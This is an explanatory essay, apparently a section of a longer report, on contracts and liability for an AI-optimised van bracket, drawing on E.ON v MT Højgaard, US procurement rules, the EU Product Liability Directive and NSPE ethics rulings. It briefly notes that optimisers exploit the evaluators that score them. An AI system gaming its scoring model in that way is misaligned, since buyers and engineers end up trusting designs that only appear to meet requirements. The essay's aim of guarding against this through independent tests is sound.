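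E.ON's 20-year requirement gave it less protection than it appeared to. Another part of the contract made the contractor responsible only for defects that appeared within 24 months of handover, and barred almost every later claim. The connections slipped within the 24 months, but if they had held for another year, E.ON would probably have paid for the repairs itself.

The judges leaned towards reading the sentence as the contractor's promise that the foundations were designed to last 20 years. E.ON would then have had 24 months to discover that they were not. This reading helps a buyer who can test quickly. A fatigue test reproduces 15 years of vibration in a few days, so the van maker could show in the first month that a bracket will not last, without waiting for one to break on the road.

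No structure at sea can be certain to last 20 years, so the court also had to decide what "ensure" meant. It looked to J101, which sets a target annual probability of failure between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, or between 0.2% and 0.02% over 20 years. A buyer can avoid this argument by writing the acceptable failure rate into the contract.

The contract also required the contractor, if it left out shear keys, to demonstrate "with test data" that the connection could carry the load without them. This requirement might have prevented the failure, because measurements on a real connection would not have depended on the wrong number in the standard.

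### Fitness for purpose without a written promise

If a contract does not mention fitness for purpose, the law of sale may still require it. In most US states, a seller impliedly warrants that its goods suit the buyer's particular purpose if it has reason to know that purpose and knows that the buyer is relying on its skill. English law has a similar rule for business sellers. The parties can often exclude this warranty, and suppliers usually try to do so in their standard terms.

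The note about the bracket's purpose is useful evidence because it proves that the supplier knew about the connector and the 15 years. A very detailed specification can work against the buyer, because it suggests that the buyer was relying on its own judgement. This is another reason to specify results.

It also matters whether the van maker buys brackets or only a design file. A seller of professional design services normally promises to use reasonable skill and care, not to achieve a particular result. MT Højgaard had met that standard, so E.ON would have lost under such a contract. What counts as reasonable care in running an optimiser is an open question, but a court might well expect an engineer to check the winning design independently of the model that scored it, since optimisers' tendency to exploit such models is well documented.

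Suppliers are reluctant to guarantee results. Building's *A fitness for purpose obligation has been ratified by the highest court* reports that contract negotiators oppose any hint of such a warranty, partly because insurance policies may not cover it. Without that cover, the buyer may win in court against a company that cannot pay. Lacey, in *Not Too Slender a Thread*, advises both sides to distinguish clearly between duties of skill and care and guarantees of performance, so that the supplier can check with its broker what its insurance covers.

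### Verification, inspection and hidden defects

Large buyers already have tools for specifying and checking parts they did not design. MIL-STD-961, the US defence standard for writing specifications, puts requirements in one section and their verification in the next, and calls for a matching verification for every requirement. This would have exposed many of the gaps described in earlier sections, because a requirement with no verification listed is easy to spot. The verification method also has to be good, since "verified by analysis" could mean that the supplier runs its own evaluator again.

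The US Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs most federal purchases, has long provided for first article testing. The supplier submits an early unit, and production waits until it passes. This catches a bracket that does not fit or bends under its rated load, but rarely a fault that appears in one bracket out of twenty or only after a year's use.

The regulation's standard inspection clause for fixed-price supplies makes the buyer's acceptance final, except in cases of fraud, gross mistakes amounting to fraud, and latent defects. A latent defect is one that existed at acceptance but that a reasonable inspection would not have found. The clause does not add requirements that the buyer forgot, so a bracket that cracks after a year because nobody set a fatigue requirement may not have a latent defect. The supplier can reply that the bracket met every requirement and so had no defect.

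The government began rewriting the entire regulation in 2025, so a buyer who wants these protections should copy their wording into the contract instead of citing a clause number.

Running more tests and receiving more files can also weaken a buyer's later claim, because the supplier can more easily argue that the buyer should have found the fault. E.ON's contract addressed this by stating that the contractor remained liable even if E.ON's engineer missed a mistake.

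### Injuries, and the rules for buying AI systems

A contract binds only the companies that sign it, so a driver injured when the control unit comes loose can still claim under product liability law. The EU's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products without proof of negligence. Its definition of a product includes software and the digital files that control manufacturing machines, so a supplier that sells only a printable bracket file may also be liable.

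The van maker and its supplier can agree how to share the cost, but they cannot remove the injured person's rights by contract. As a component maker, the supplier has a defence if the defect in the bracket comes from the van's design or from the van maker's instructions. It is much less clear whether an omission from a specification counts as an instruction.

The directive also lets courts order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer does not, the court can presume that the product was defective, so both companies have a reason to keep records of the search.

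In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-22, which tells US agencies how to buy AI systems and services. It covers matters such as data rights and dependence on one vendor. A bracket designed by AI is not itself an AI system, so compliance with these rules would not show that it can hold a control unit.

### Who answers for the design

Professional bodies have dealt with AI-assisted design more directly. The US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) publishes ethics rulings on example cases. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* is one such ruling, about an engineer who used unfamiliar AI software to draft a report and a set of plans for groundwater equipment. The engineer checked the report thoroughly but the plans only cursorily. The client then found that dimensions were misaligned and that safety features required by local regulations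 were missing.

The ethics board ruled that the engineer had acted unethically by failing to keep "responsible charge" of the plans, but it did not object to the software. NSPE defines responsible charge as active involvement in the engineering from conception to completion, and states that reviewing drawings after someone else has prepared them is not enough.

That definition is hard to apply to a search that tries thousands of candidates, because no engineer can take part in each one. The ruling suggests a workable interpretation by comparing the software to an intern. The engineer must "outline solution guidelines and constraints" for the intern, then challenge and understand the intern's proposals. For an optimised bracket, this would mean the engineer chooses the objective, constraints and evaluator, and can explain why the winning design has its shape. An engineer who only signs a finished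 shape would not meet the definition.

The board also found no ethical duty to tell the client that AI was used unless the contract requires it, although it recommended disclosure when AI does a substantial part of the work. A buyer who wants to know therefore has to require disclosure in the contract.

State licensing boards take a similar view. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors treats AI software as a tool and does not ban it. According to NCDOT's *Ethics Program* (2026), training slides from North Carolina's transport department, that state's rules require engineers to have direct control and full professional knowledge of the work they certify, and to be able to change or reject it throughout its development. In its position statement *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), NSPE asks that people who design or oversee AI systems that affect public safety meet the standards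 for licensed engineers.

NSPE does not seem to have published a later ethics case on AI. These rules also leave out many parts suppliers, because most US states exempt engineers who work for a manufacturer from licensing. A bracket may have no licensed engineer responsible for it unless the buyer asks for one.

### Contract terms for the bracket

Buyers have few precedents to follow, because companies rarely publish their contracts for AI-designed parts and there seems to be no reported judgment about the failure of one. The terms below apply the older rules to the van bracket. They assume an order of 20,000 brackets at €15 each, or €300,000. The costs are invented to show rough proportions.

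| Term | Wording | Cost | Supplier's likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The supplier shall state the objective, each constraint, the evaluator, and each condition on which it knows the design depends. | €2,000 | It reveals trade secrets. |
| Models and logs | The supplier shall deliver the geometry and simulation files, and shall keep the search logs for 15 years. | €5,000 | A competitor could make the bracket from the files. |
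| Buyer-held tests | The buyer shall test 20 brackets under loads that it draws from the stated ranges and reveals afterwards. | €30,000 | It could fail a test that it had no chance to prepare for. |
| Retest | After each change to the geometry, material or process, the supplier shall deliver no changed bracket until the new version has passed tests under new loads. | Up to €30,000 per change | It makes small improvements too expensive. |
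| Warranty | For 15 years, the supplier shall replace each bracket that fails within the stated loads and temperatures, and shall pay for the labour. | €50,000 if 1% fail | Its insurance may not cover this, and it cannot see how drivers treat the vans. |
| Responsible engineer | A named engineer shall direct the work from the choice of objective to the final tests, and shall sign the results. | €10,000 | No one can review every candidate. |

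The disclosure term requires the supplier to state what the optimiser was scored on, but lets it keep its search method secret. The last part of the term matters most, because it means the supplier no longer gains by keeping quiet about a known gap. If the supplier has noticed that the bracket depends on both bolts staying tight, it has to tell the buyer.

An independent laboratory can hold the files and logs and release them only after a failure or if the supplier goes out of business. This answers most of the objection about competitors, but the buyer cannot inspect the files before accepting the design. As a compromise, the supplier can let the buyer's test engineer read them at its office.

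A supplier can fairly complain about secret tests if they check something the contract does not mention. Here the contract states the range of loads, and only the loads chosen from that range are secret. The laboratory can record these loads before the supplier delivers, so that the buyer cannot invent a harder test later. The contract should also say that passing the tests does not reduce the supplier's liability, as E.ON's contract did for its engineer's reviews.

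The retest term needs a clear trigger. A change in the geometry file is a better trigger than "re-optimisation", because any edit changes the file's digital fingerprint, whereas a supplier could call a new search a correction. Since the six fatigue tests in the full plan take more than three weeks on one machine, the parties could agree that a changed label needs no test and that a small change away from the loaded members needs only the simulated tests. The buyer's engineer, not the supplier, should decide which changes qualify.

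The warranty is the largest item, but most of it is not a new cost. If replacing a failed bracket costs €250 with labour and 1% of brackets fail, repairs average €2.50 per bracket, whoever pays. The warranty moves that cost to the company that chose the design. The supplier will charge extra for taking on the risk, as contractors do. Harrison Goo, a construction lawyer, expects a weaker Spearin rule to lead to larger contingencies and higher bids. He also expects bidders to ask more questions about which lines are design specifications, and those questions would give the buyer a free review of the specification.

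The supplier's difficulty is that nobody knows the failure rate. After six passes in the fatigue test, the rate could still be as high as 39%, and repairs would then cost about €98 per bracket, more than six times the bracket's price. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 300 passes, or more than three years on one machine. The two companies could share the cost of faster tests at higher loads, or cap the supplier's total payments at an amount its insurer accepts.

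The warranty covers only the stated operating envelope, so if a mechanic stands on the unit and breaks the bracket, the van maker pays. The two sides may disagree about what happened, so it helps to agree in advance which laboratory will examine the broken parts.

The contract should state the named engineer's required qualifications and what "direct the work" includes, because the supplier may be exempt from licensing. It should also require the supplier to name a replacement if the engineer leaves. The company remains liable for the bracket. The engineer's job is to make sure somebody has understood the design before the van maker relies on it.

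Without any retests, the terms cost €97,000 in total, about a third of the order's price. A single batch of 500 brackets costs €7,500, and the buyer's tests alone would cost four times as much. For an order of that size, the van maker should probably buy a heavier bracket of a type that has already survived on other vans.
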